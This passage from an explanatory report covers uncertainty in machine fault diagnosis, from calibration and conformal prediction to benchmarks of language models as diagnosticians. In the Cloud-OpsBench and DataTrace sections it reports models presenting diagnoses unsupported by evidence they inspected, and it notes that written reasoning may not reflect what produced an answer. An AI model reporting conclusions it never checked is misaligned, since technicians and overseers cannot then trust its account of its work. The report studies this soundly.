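Averaged over the twelve transfers, the calibration error was 58 per cent with no repair and 46 per cent for a baseline that stopped after the second step. The full method reduced it to 13 per cent, and a variant that gave more weight to old recordings resembling the new ones reduced it to 11 per cent. Accuracy rose from 47 per cent for the baseline to 54 or 55 per cent, so the repaired network was still wrong in nearly half of all cases, but its confidence scores matched its accuracy more closely on all twelve transfers. On the hardest transfer for the temperature-scaled version, where accuracy was 30 per cent, the calibration error fell from 63 per cent without repair to 28 per cent, which is still large.

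Forest and Fink fitted the temperature only on recordings from the old condition. They attribute its success under the new condition to the second step, which had made the two sets of recordings look alike. More flexible corrections fitted the old condition better but left errors of 31 and 35 per cent under the new one.

The method needs recordings from the new condition before anyone can use it there, and it assumes that both conditions have the same faults. The study also doesn't test the method on a different machine. Each of its thirteen labels stands for one physical bearing, so a network could succeed by recognising the same bearing at another speed.

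Later studies show that correcting a model's confidence can fail under new conditions if engineers skip the alignment step. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images and found that temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce the calibration error under heavy cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts, corrections of this kind could leave image classifiers worse calibrated than no correction at all. Both studies tested image classifiers, but the same problem applies to pumps, because the old data doesn't indicate how far confidence should fall on the new data.

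*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a correction for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the link between inputs and labels stays the same. It reports lower calibration errors on simulated data. A change of load may roughly fit the definition of covariate shift, but loose bolts don't, because a reading that used to mean misalignment can now mean something else.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

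An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. Training leads the models to similar answers on inputs that resemble the training data. It does not constrain their answers in the same way on very different inputs, so those answers tend to vary more, and the disagreement can serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar.

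Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, applied this to consistency-based diagnosis, which compares measurements with a model of healthy behaviour. They trained each network only on healthy data, to predict what a sensor should read and how noisy the reading should be. The disagreement among M networks is the variance of their predictions:

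U = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

where μₘ is one network's prediction and μ̄ the average. Suppose five networks predict the pump's healthy vibration. At the usual speed they give 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 millimetres per second, so U is 0.004. At a speed they have never met they give 1.5, 2.0, 3.5, 4.5 and 6.0, and U is 2.7. A measured 7 is strong evidence of a fault in the first case and weak evidence in the second.

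If U exceeds a limit set on the training data, the system marks the reading as out of range and draws no conclusion from it. Otherwise it reports a fault when the gap between measurement and prediction is more than about 2.6 times the predicted noise, which should give false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The researchers put more effort into avoiding false alarms than into catching every fault, because a false alarm can rule out the true cause, while reporting no fault leaves every possible cause under consideration.

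The rule was tested on a simulated pair of water tanks, the exhaust treatment system of a heavy truck and the air path of a petrol engine. The figures compare the system without the disagreement check to the system with it.

| | False alarms from single residuals | Missed responses from single residuals | Faults the whole system missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 9.1% → 2.2% | 23% → 44% | 15% → 17% |
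| Truck exhaust | 4.7% → 4.0% | 64% → 73% | 48% → 51% |
| Engine | 0.7% → 0.4% | 58% → 67% | 36% → 38% |

False alarms fell and missed faults rose on all three systems. Faults, like harmless changes, create unfamiliar data, so the check can discard readings that would have revealed a fault. Mohammadi and colleagues report that a combined measure of detection errors still improved on all three systems, and they attribute this to harmless changes outnumbering discarded faults in their data. At a plant with steady operation and dangerous faults, the harm from missed faults could outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

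An ensemble can also miss a change. If oil temperature made no difference to the predictions during training, the five networks' predictions will still match when the oil overheats. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data using every input, including those that don't affect the predictions, did better than the ensemble on the tanks and the truck but worse on the engine. Such boundaries become less reliable as the number of inputs grows.

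Disagreement among models is a useful warning, but a diagnosis is not reliable just because they all agree. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) tested three models on the Jiangnan University bearing recordings, with one operating condition held out of training. Where only two of the three models agreed, the diagnosis was wrong 73 per cent of the time. All three agreed in 28 per cent of cases, and they were wrong in 29 per cent of those.

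### Returning "unknown"

A system can also return "unknown" when a recording doesn't fit the proposed fault well enough. The engineer chooses a measure of fit and sets a threshold that nearly all familiar cases pass. The simplest measure is the top softmax score, but the loose-bolt case would pass with a score of 98 per cent.

*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) compared several measures on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, with one fault at a time left out of training. Six existing methods wrongly rejected only 1 to 2 per cent of familiar cases, but on average, each accepted more than half of the unknown faults as familiar. Overall accuracy was lower with the largest raw score (73 per cent) than with the softmax percentage (83 per cent).

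The same fault looks different in different operating modes, and a single region wide enough to cover every mode can also include unknown faults. The study's own method therefore divides each fault's training cases into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to a new case, and measures the distance in units of that cluster's spread. If the distance is extreme compared with those of the training cases, the system returns "unknown". It accepted 1.28 per cent of unknown-fault cases as familiar and rejected 1.12 per cent of familiar ones.

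Those figures are impressive, but every operating mode in the test had also appeared in training. If the plant slows the pump to a speed that wasn't in the training data, an ordinary bearing defect may fall far from every cluster, and the system would label it "unknown". The responder can't tell from that label whether the fault is new or only the speed is.

Success with one new fault also does not reliably predict success with another. When the left-out fault was the loss of a feed stream, all seven methods got more than 91 per cent of cases right. With another left-out fault and one pair of operating modes, the six existing methods got between 56 and 63 per cent right.

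New faults that resemble known ones are the hardest to reject. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) argues that a higher threshold is the wrong response to them. Its method accepts a case only if there is enough evidence specific to the predicted class. This substantially reduced confident false acceptances on image collections that include birds and aircraft. The gain may not be as large on vibration data, where the signals from a loose bolt and a misaligned shaft may differ less than images of two bird species.

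Yu and colleagues replace softmax with a measure of the evidence for each of K faults. The method adds 1 to each fault's evidence and sums the results to get S, and the uncertainty is K/S. With three faults and evidence of 40, 1 and 1, the uncertainty is 3/45, or 7 per cent. With evidence of 0.2 for each, it is 83 per cent, an outcome that softmax cannot express. But evidence of 5 for each gives an uncertainty of only 17 per cent, even though it favours none of the three faults, so an operator would need to see the probabilities as well. The network can also still assign plenty of evidence to a known fault when a new fault resembles it.

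### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible causes instead of one cause with a percentage. The engineer chooses how often the set should contain the true cause, and the method determines how large the set must be.

Suppose a plant has 199 confirmed diagnoses that were not used in training, and its staff want sets of possible causes that contain the true cause 90 per cent of the time.

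1. For each of the 199 cases, take the probability the classifier gave to the true cause and subtract it from 1. A high score means the truth surprised the classifier.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉, where n is the number of cases and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 200 × 0.9, so the 180th score becomes the threshold. Say it is 0.92.
3. For a new alarm, score every cause in the same way and return each one at or below the threshold.

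If the classifier gives the bearing 80 per cent, cavitation 12, misalignment 5 and the sensor 3, the scores are 0.20, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.97. The set is {bearing, cavitation}.

The guarantee holds if the new case is exchangeable with the other 199, meaning that any of the 200 was equally likely to come last. The score of its true cause is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 200, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 180. This is true even if the classifier is bad, but a bad classifier produces larger sets.

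The number of confirmed cases limits the target a plant can set. With 50 cases and a target of 99 per cent, the formula requires the 51st score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return every cause. Even with 199 cases, the 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the plant might have drawn. For the set it has, the long-run rate will probably be between about 86 and 94 per cent.

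The guarantee is also an average over alarms, so it doesn't apply to a particular pump on a particular day or to each fault separately. If 190 of 200 alarms come from common faults and 10 from a rare one, sets that contain the true fault in 180 of the common cases and none of the rare ones still reach 90 per cent. An engineer can set a separate threshold for each fault, but the method then needs at least nine confirmed cases of a fault before it can exclude that fault from any set at the 90 per cent level.

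When several components can be faulty at once, a confidence percentage may refer to each component or to the whole machine. In *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*, Bùi used data from a hydraulic rig with four components. Prediction sets that aimed for 95 per cent on each component contained the whole rig's true state in only about 82 per cent of operating cycles, close to the 81 per cent expected if the four components were independent. The sets for all four components were correct for ten cycles in a row roughly half the time.

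All of these figures depend on conditions staying the same. When Bùi applied a version calibrated for whole ten-cycle blocks to cycles in which the rig had not yet settled, coverage fell from 95 to 83 per cent with one of the two classifiers. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage failed when the images came from a new source, and that it could also fail when the frequency of each class changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new source restored coverage, but a newly installed pump has no confirmed diagnoses to recalibrate on.

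A plant that detects such a change may still not know whether to stop trusting the prediction sets. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, two statistical tests detected a shift in every task but did not distinguish the tasks where coverage collapsed from those where it held. An adaptive method recovered the average coverage but made the sets much less informative.

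The method cannot identify faults missing from its list. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) points out that existing methods assume a known, finite list of labels. If one alarm in ten comes from loose bolts or another unlisted cause, and the sets contain the true cause for 90 per cent of the rest, they contain it for 81 per cent of all alarms. In Bùi's test, the separate 95 per cent sets left at least one component with no possible state in 8 to 10 per cent of ordinary cycles, so an empty set does not necessarily indicate a new fault.

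### Whether a set of four causes helps

Mei and colleagues present conformal prediction as a remedy for the collapse in accuracy between their two rigs. They recalibrated on labelled data from the new rig, which made the calibration and test cases exchangeable again, and the prediction sets reached their target of containing the true label 90 per cent of the time. Across ten combinations of network and transfer direction, the average set held between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four possible labels. A method that ignored the recording and included each label with 90 per cent probability would also reach the target, with an average of 3.6 labels. Three of the ten combinations produced larger sets than that on average.

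They also claim that their method keeps false alarms below a chosen limit, but their decision rule doesn't support this. The rule reports a fault whenever the set contains any fault label, even if it also contains "healthy". Since only one of the four labels is "healthy", every set with two or more labels counts as a fault.

The pump has only four candidate causes, so a set of four doesn't narrow the operator's list. It does show that the classifier can't narrow it, which "misalignment, 98 per cent" would have hidden. In a plant with two hundred components, a set of four would save most of the search. The value of a set also depends on what its members have in common. Bearing defect and misalignment both justify switching to the standby pump, so an operator given that pair can act without knowing which is the true cause.

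Higher coverage can make a set too large to be useful. Bùi's sets had to contain an average of 104 of the 144 possible states with one classifier, and 14 with the other, to include the correct states of all four hydraulic components for ten cycles at a time.

### Can a model recognise what it has never seen?

Some researchers expect better uncertainty methods to solve the problem of new faults. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) found that all the networks detected most of the unfamiliar data drawn from the Case Western bearings, and that ensembles did best. The Tennessee Eastman result supports this view more strongly. All seven methods used the same sensor readings, so the ones that accepted half of the unknown-fault cases failed to use information those readings contained.

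Others doubt that such results generalise. *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough* (2020) observes that far more lies outside the training data than inside it, so success on a few unfamiliar kinds of data proves little about the rest. The DENet researchers built a network that predicts a bearing frequency alongside its diagnosis. They found that both outputs could be wrong at the same time, and concluded that catching such errors requires evidence from outside the network.

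*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) argues for consistency-based diagnosis, which can detect a new fault as a departure from healthy behavior. This method detects the fault in the loose-bolt case but doesn't identify it as loose bolts. The model of healthy behavior is also less reliable at unfamiliar speeds, as the ensemble experiments showed.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a new fault produces data that differ from those of known faults. If loose bolts produce a recording unlike any in training, a good rejection method can flag it, and the recent results suggest that many systems in use could do this far better than they do. If the recording is the same as one from misaligned shafts, no analysis of it can tell the two faults apart. These studies don't establish how often new faults in real plants produce the same data as known ones, because the researchers chose which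 faults to leave out of training. A novelty warning is therefore worth acting on, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the fault is familiar.

A technician can easily check the pump without the classifier by holding a portable meter first to the pump's foot and then to the base beneath it. If the foot shakes much more than the base, the joint between them is probably loose, whatever the classifier displays. But the technician has to suspect the bolts to make this check, and a confident diagnosis of "misalignment" gives them no reason to.

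## Language models as diagnosticians

A classifier can't report loose bolts if it has no label for them, but a language model might, because it answers in free text and its training data covers far more faults than any one plant has recorded. The model can also use the manual, the repair log and a technician's note along with the vibration measurements. Engineers use language models in three roles, each of which can fail in a different way.

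| Role | At the pump | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing from data | The model reads a summary of the vibration signal and names a fault | It misreads the figures or calls a healthy machine faulty |
| Combining diagnoses | The model reads the summary and a classifier's verdict, then gives a final answer | It ignores a correct verdict or copies a wrong one |
| Putting a finished diagnosis into words | The model turns "outer-race defect" into a work order | It adds claims that the diagnosis doesn't support |

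When a language model only writes up a diagnosis, its errors can mislead a technician but don't change the diagnosis. DENet's report generator, for example, invented estimates of a bearing's remaining life. In the other two roles, the model makes the diagnosis.

Recent models are still poor at diagnosing bearings from numerical summaries of vibration. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Donghwan Kim, an independent researcher, tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on text summaries of the Case Western recordings. Given general statistics, such as the share of vibration energy in each frequency band, the models chose the correct label from four options 41 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Adding the bearing's strike frequencies and the peaks near them raised accuracy to 66 per cent. A random forest, a conventional classifier that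 combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 96 per cent, though its training data could include other recordings of the same bearings. On the Paderborn bearings, the models classified about nine in ten healthy samples as damaged.

### Combining a specialist with a language model

A language model could still be useful alongside a better classifier if the two make different mistakes. Kim's main test of this used 150 runs of the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, 25 healthy and 25 with each of five faults. The specialist model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on 300 other runs. Each language model received a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and answered three times.

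1. It diagnosed the run from the summary alone.
2. It received exactly the same prompt again.
3. It received the summary together with the specialist's diagnosis.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently even on its least random setting, so without the repeat, a tester could mistake a random change for an effect of the specialist's advice.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone, average of seven | 64.7% |
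| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Ideal selector | 92.8% |

The specialist's diagnosis improved the language models by 12.8 percentage points. But a plant that already had the specialist would have lost 5.9 points by letting a language model make the final decision (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 12.0). The ideal selector, which counts as correct whenever either source is correct, shows the most that choosing between the two could gain. Nobody could build it, because that would require knowing the right answer in advance.

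The combination can fail in two ways. In a missed correction, the language model is initially wrong and the specialist is right, but the final answer stays wrong. In a harmful acceptance, the language model is initially right and the specialist is wrong, and the final answer becomes wrong. The counts below cover all 1,050 cases (150 runs for each of seven models).

| Right before combining | Cases | Final answer right |
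|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 |
| Specialist only | 295 | 155 |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 |

There were 140 missed corrections in 295 opportunities (47 per cent) and 15 harmful acceptances in 99 (15 per cent). The table also shows that the final answer was wrong in 149 cases that the specialist had got right, and right in only 87 that the specialist had got wrong. The difference of 62 cases out of 1,050 accounts for the 5.9-point loss. A safety test that only measures how often models copy wrong advice would have missed most of this loss.

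The prompt's wording may have contributed. It described the specialist's diagnosis as a prior that was "not itself physical evidence", and Kim accepts that this could have made the models more likely to discount the diagnosis.

The averages conceal very different habits.

| Model | Alone | With specialist | Corrections used | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
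| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the specialist's 15 corrections and matched the specialist's score only because its own reading was just as accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 was the weakest model when working alone, but it finished with the highest score, one run ahead of the specialist, by copying the specialist almost every time. Neither model was good at judging which source to believe in a given case.

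### Why an instruction to arbitrate didn't help

As a possible remedy, Kim added an instruction telling the model that both sources were fallible and that it should choose the diagnosis better supported by the evidence, without automatically deferring to either source. Harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161. Accuracy fell from 77.4 to 76.1 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

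The instruction seems to have made the models less likely to accept the specialist's answer in general, without making them better at recognising when it was wrong. Better arbitration would have lowered both error rates, but the missed-correction rate rose by 7 points while the harmful-acceptance rate fell by 9. When only one source was right, it was the specialist three times out of four, so accepting the specialist's answer less often across the board loses more correct answers than it gains.

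Showing each model its own earlier answer as well shifted the errors further toward missed corrections, which rose to 215. Harmful acceptances disappeared, and accuracy fell to 72.2 per cent. The models may have stuck to their earlier answer because it was theirs or because it always came just before the request for a decision. The gap also remained when Kim replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which scored 84.0 per cent alone and 78.2 per cent with a language model added.

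More reasoning effort made the models better at diagnosis but not clearly better at choosing between their own diagnosis and the specialist's. Kim tested this on the four models for which the "high" setting made a reliable difference in preliminary runs. Their accuracy rose by 5.2 points when they worked alone and by 2.2 points when they worked with the specialist, though the second gain could be chance. They made fewer mistakes that needed correcting, but still missed about half of the available corrections (84 of 165 on the low setting and 69 of 134 on the high one).

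### How much depends on healthy runs

The specialist in this test reported a fault in 14 of the 25 healthy runs (56 per cent), while the language models alone did so in only 5 per cent of healthy cases and the combination in 10 per cent. All but one of the harmful acceptances came from copying one of the specialist's false alarms. On runs with a real fault, however, the specialist was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the combination.

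The overall ranking therefore depends on how common faults are. Only one run in six was healthy. If each source's accuracy on healthy runs and its accuracy on faulty runs stayed the same, the combination would overtake the specialist once about 26 per cent of runs were healthy. Most plants are healthy far more often than that. Operators would probably also adjust a specialist with so many false alarms before using it. They might well accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous fault, but plain accuracy gives both errors the same weight.

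Kim also chose the specialist partly for its mistakes. Candidates had to make at least 15 errors in a preliminary test, and the rule favoured the one that was wrong more often on cases that language models got right. This left enough disagreement to study, but it makes the nine-point gap between the specialist and the ideal selector a poor guide to what another plant could gain.

The bearing results are less clear. Of 22 comparisons on the Paderborn and XJTU-SY bearings, one showed a reliable gain over the better single source, three showed a reliable loss, and 18 showed no reliable difference. All 28 comparisons on the Case Western bearings favoured the better single source, but the two specialists there made only three and six errors, which left almost nothing to correct. The fifth dataset came from the study's only commercial production equipment, a machine that etches semiconductor wafers.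 Its test used planted advice instead of a specialist model, and wrong advice overturned 6 of 23 correct answers. Kim, the sole author, has not yet released the code.

### Evidence that protects a right answer

Physical evidence made the models harder to mislead on the Case Western bearings. In this test, the prompt claimed that an engineer who had inspected the machine suspected a particular fault, and the fault was wrong. Kim measured harmful switching as

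H = P(wrong after advice | right at first) − P(wrong on the repeat | right at first)

The second term removes changes that would have happened without advice. To keep the comparison fair, Kim counted only the cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from both the general statistics and the fuller physical evidence. On average, harmful switching fell from 0.34 with the general statistics to 0.10 with the physical evidence. It fell from 0.67 to 0.19 for Qwen 3.8 but stayed at 0.21 for GLM-5.3. Each model had between 14 and 36 such cases, so the figures for individual models are rough.

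A similar attempt on the chemical plant failed. Kim grouped the same measurements by subsystem, and harmful switching went from 0.107 to 0.124, a difference within the range of chance. The most plausible reason is that regrouping the plant's measurements added no fact that could contradict the advice, whereas the bearing evidence did. For example, a peak 1 Hz from the outer-race strike frequency directly contradicts an engineer's suspicion that the fault is in the inner race.

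Better evidence can also introduce new errors. On the XJTU-SY bearings, adding physical evidence cut the share of faulty recordings misclassified as healthy from 48 per cent to under 1 per cent, but raised the share of healthy recordings misclassified as faulty from 26 to 88 per cent. Overall accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, so a plant that monitored only accuracy would not notice the increase in false alarms.

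### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also reach a correct diagnosis after a poor investigation. This is easier to study in software, where testers can log every query a model makes and know exactly which evidence it saw. The results here all concern software faults, and nobody has run an equivalent test on physical machines at this scale.

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 754 faults of 57 types in two demonstration web applications, an online shop and a ticket-booking site. They recorded what the diagnostic tools showed during each fault and replayed those recordings, so every model investigated the same incidents. Each model started with a user's complaint and had up to 20 steps to query logs, settings, connections and source code. Its answer counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault.

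For each case, the researchers also wrote down which facts an investigator needs to establish. In one, the shop's currency service stopped working because the software that routes requests was looking for programs with two labels, while the currency program carried only one of them. The required evidence was

M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)]

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". M₁ is the fact that requests have nowhere to go, M₂ the labels the router wants, M₃ the labels the program has, and M₄ a configuration file that shows both sets. A model that finds M₁ and M₂ can guess the rest and be right, but it has never seen the mismatch it reports.

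GPT-5 diagnosed 68 per cent of cases correctly on each application, but it collected complete evidence in only 39 per cent of shop cases and 40 per cent of ticket cases. Diagnoses that were correct but lacked complete evidence made up 33.1 per cent of all shop cases and 29.4 per cent of all ticket cases. To check whether the scoring was too strict, Wang and colleagues read 100 such runs from three models. In 73 of them, the model had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it had guessed while other causes were still possible. The other five had established the fault by a valid route that the scoring didn't count.

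One of their cases shows that a model can reach a correct diagnosis with little evidence. A service's response time had risen from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and the model attributed this to a deliberate delay in the program's code. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the model had never opened it. A technician who orders a new bearing based only on a high vibration reading is doing much the same thing.

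Models can also create misleading evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a type of failure in which a model tests a connection using the wrong port number. The connection fails because the port is wrong, but the model treats this as a symptom of the fault. Placing a portable vibration meter on the wrong part of a pump could have the same effect.

How engineers organise a model's investigation greatly affects the results. GLM-5.1 collected complete evidence in 38 per cent of ticket cases when run in a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls, and in 81 per cent when run in Codex, OpenAI's framework for coding agents. Accuracy rose by less, from 55 to 67 per cent. The Codex investigations used about 60 per cent more text, and vendors charge by the amount of text. More text did not always bring better results, since another framework, OpenCode, used even more than Codex and did worse on both measures.

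Many maintenance systems rely on records of earlier incidents. Giving a model three past investigations with similar symptoms raised average accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent on the shop but lowered it from 58 to 56 per cent on the ticket site. Incidents with similar symptoms can have different causes, so a model that follows a past example may misdiagnose the current fault.

### Error messages as shortcuts

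In the conference paper *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) found the same gap in data pipelines, programs that pass figures from one table to the next. In their running example, a company's daily revenue appears as $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier supplied the previous day's exchange rates. They count a diagnosis as supported if it names the faulty table and the model has inspected at least half of the tables in the chain from that table to the wrong figure.

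Seven leading models each attempted 64 tasks twice. On average, they got 48 per cent correct, and about 18 per cent of their correct answers lacked support. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 69 per cent correct and 59 per cent both correct and supported. Accuracy fell towards zero when the faulty object was five steps from the symptom, though few tasks involved that distance.

Of the 326 correct diagnoses in cases with an explicit error, 75 lacked support. All 105 correct diagnoses in cases where a figure was wrong but raised no error had support. An error message often names the offending column, so a model can repeat the name without tracing the fault. When Kwok and colleagues hid the logs but kept the precise message, the models located faults almost as well as before. When they also made the message vague, accuracy and lucky guesses both fell. A machine alarm that reads "bearing vibration high"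 might lead to the same problem, because it names a component before anybody has investigated.

Training can reduce the problem if it rewards a model for inspecting relevant evidence on the way to a correct answer. When Kwok and colleagues trained a small open model this way, the share of its correct diagnoses that were unsupported fell from 16 to 5 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 29 to 37 per cent. Training the same model to imitate stored reference solutions lowered its accuracy to 17 per cent and raised the unsupported share to half.

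The measure has weaknesses. It counts only one chain of evidence per task, and in 7 of the 64 tasks a model could follow a legitimate shorter route and still fall below the halfway mark. Inspecting a table also doesn't prove that the model used what was in it.

Another approach is to grade the model's written reasoning. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six openly available models through 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud faults. They gave the models ready-made alerts and a map of how the components depend on one another, so that mistakes would come from reasoning rather than data handling. The models had to give a reason for every query and describe the path the fault had taken. A second language model, which the researchers compared with human raters, then searched the reasoning for 16 kinds of failure, some of which predicted whether the final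 answer would be right. Grading the reasoning can reveal a misreading that a log of the model's queries would miss. But the log is stronger evidence, because a model's written reasons don't always reflect what produced its answer.

### Choosing the next test

A technician narrows down the causes of a pump alarm by choosing checks whose results would differ depending on the cause. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tests whether language models can do this in simulated production systems such as greenhouses, bioreactors and data centres. In each system, a hidden cause has reduced performance, and the model has 15 experiments to find it. In each experiment, the model can either measure 400 units as they currently run, or change any of about 25 controls on a new batch of 400 and measure the results.

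Measurements taken without changing anything are often misleading. If operators turn up the cooling on machines that are already overheating, breakdowns will be more common on machines with strong cooling, and a model that relies only on this pattern may recommend less cooling. The researchers built nine kinds of trap like this into the systems. A model's answer passed if its fix achieved at least 90 per cent of the possible improvement and its explanation of the cause was mostly correct.

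GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 per cent of the 54 systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. The table shows how far the first-run investigations got, as the percentage that reached each point.

| | Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | Tried a fix that works | Recommended a fix that works | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
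| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Across all twelve models, a model that had tried a working fix went on to recommend it 95 per cent of the time. The models could recognise a good result but had trouble designing an experiment that would produce one. The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control but often missed the right setting or a second control that the fix needed.

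No model fixed more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent faults. A pump with misaligned shafts and a pitted bearing would be an example. A model that repairs one fault may stop looking for the other because the vibration has fallen somewhat.

A simple script fixed about half of the systems, nearly as many as the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53 per cent. The script ranked the controls by how closely they tracked performance and tested them in that order. The comparison is somewhat unfair to language models because Chen and colleagues assigned each control's effect at random. Knowing how greenhouses work was therefore no help, whereas knowledge of pumps would help a model diagnose a real pump.

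The models did much better on questions that named the cause and effect to examine. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96 per cent on these questions in their best set-up, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed only 2 per cent of the repair tasks. A technician may therefore get a more reliable answer by asking whether a change in inlet pressure altered the vibration than by asking what is wrong with the pump.

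Part of the difficulty was keeping track of earlier results, since each model saw only its latest result and its own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the whole history, its pass rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 43, 22 and 31 per cent of the same systems on three runs, so a buyer can infer little about a model's usual performance from a single good demonstration.

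### How sure the model says it is

A language model can write "85 per cent" after a diagnosis, but it generates that figure as text rather than calculating it with a softmax over a fixed list of faults. Many commercial models also don't expose the raw scores needed for temperature scaling.

Microsoft researchers addressed this in 2023 with PACE-LM, a method that uses GPT-4 and a company's records of cloud incidents. It first retrieves past incidents that resemble the current one, then works in two stages.

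1. GPT-4 rates whether the retrieved incidents give it enough to judge the current one at all.
2. GPT-4 rates how well the proposed cause fits, given those incidents.

Finally, a formula combines the two ratings into a single confidence score. It is fitted so that the scores match how often diagnoses are right. The first rating is included because a proposed cause can sound convincing even when nothing similar has happened before. If a plant used the method on the pump with loose bolts, the first rating should ideally be low because the plant's log contains no such case, however well "misalignment" seemed to fit.

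The researchers reported that the resulting scores were calibrated. That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old and newer models may be better or worse calibrated. Rating the available precedents separately is still sensible, but it can fail when a new fault looks like a familiar one and the retrieved incidents all point to the wrong cause.

Several recent tests of diagnostic agents do not show how well current models' stated confidence is calibrated. Kim asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 in the bearing tests but did not report calibration. *Cloud-OpsBench*, *DataTrace* and the repair tasks of *ACED* required no confidence in the submitted answers. A vendor who says that a current model's percentages are reliable should therefore be able to produce its own test on the equipment in question.

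Many models express confidence only in words, such as "probably" or "almost certainly". A plant can test these phrases as it would test percentages, by counting how often the diagnoses that use each phrase are confirmed. If the system wrote "most likely" in 200 diagnoses and technicians confirmed 110 of them, diagnoses with that phrase were right 55 per cent of the time at that plant. A display could show that figure next to the phrase. The plant has to restart the count when the vendor changes the model or the prompt, because a new version may use the same phrase more freely.

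Asking a model again is not a reliable check on its diagnosis, because it can repeat the same mistake. In one of Kim's chemical-plant cases, Qwen 3.8 named the same wrong fault in response to the original prompt, when the prompt was repeated, and again after the specialist had supplied the correct fault.

The evidence a model inspected may be a better guide to whether its diagnosis is right than the model's self-assessment. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often diagnoses were right with complete and with incomplete evidence.

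| | Right, complete evidence | Right, incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, online shop | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, ticket site | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, online shop | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, ticket site | 54% | 6% |

Both models were much more likely to be right when they had complete evidence, though the small Qwen model still misdiagnosed roughly 40% or more of those cases. An engineer can't score the completeness of the evidence during a real incident, because the list of required facts depends on knowing the fault. But anyone can compare the log of the model's queries with its diagnosis. If the model diagnoses an outer-race defect without having requested the envelope spectrum, the technician can see that this check is missing.

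## How people respond to right and wrong diagnoses

A query log or a second reading can reveal that a diagnosis lacks support, but only if the responder looks at it and understands it. Psychologists test how often people do this by giving them an aid that is right many times in a row and then names the wrong fault. Other researchers have watched people ignore an aid that could have helped them. A plant can lose a pump if an operator believes a wrong diagnosis or dismisses a correct one.

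### Bias, complacency and trust

Suppose a pump's screen shows "outer-race bearing defect" and the technician has a portable vibration meter available. The four terms in the table describe what the technician might do next.

| Term | Meaning | At the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Letting the machine's advice replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence | The technician orders a bearing although the meter reads a healthy 2 |
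| Complacency | Checking less than the machine's record and the stakes call for | The meter stays in the drawer because the last ten diagnoses were right |
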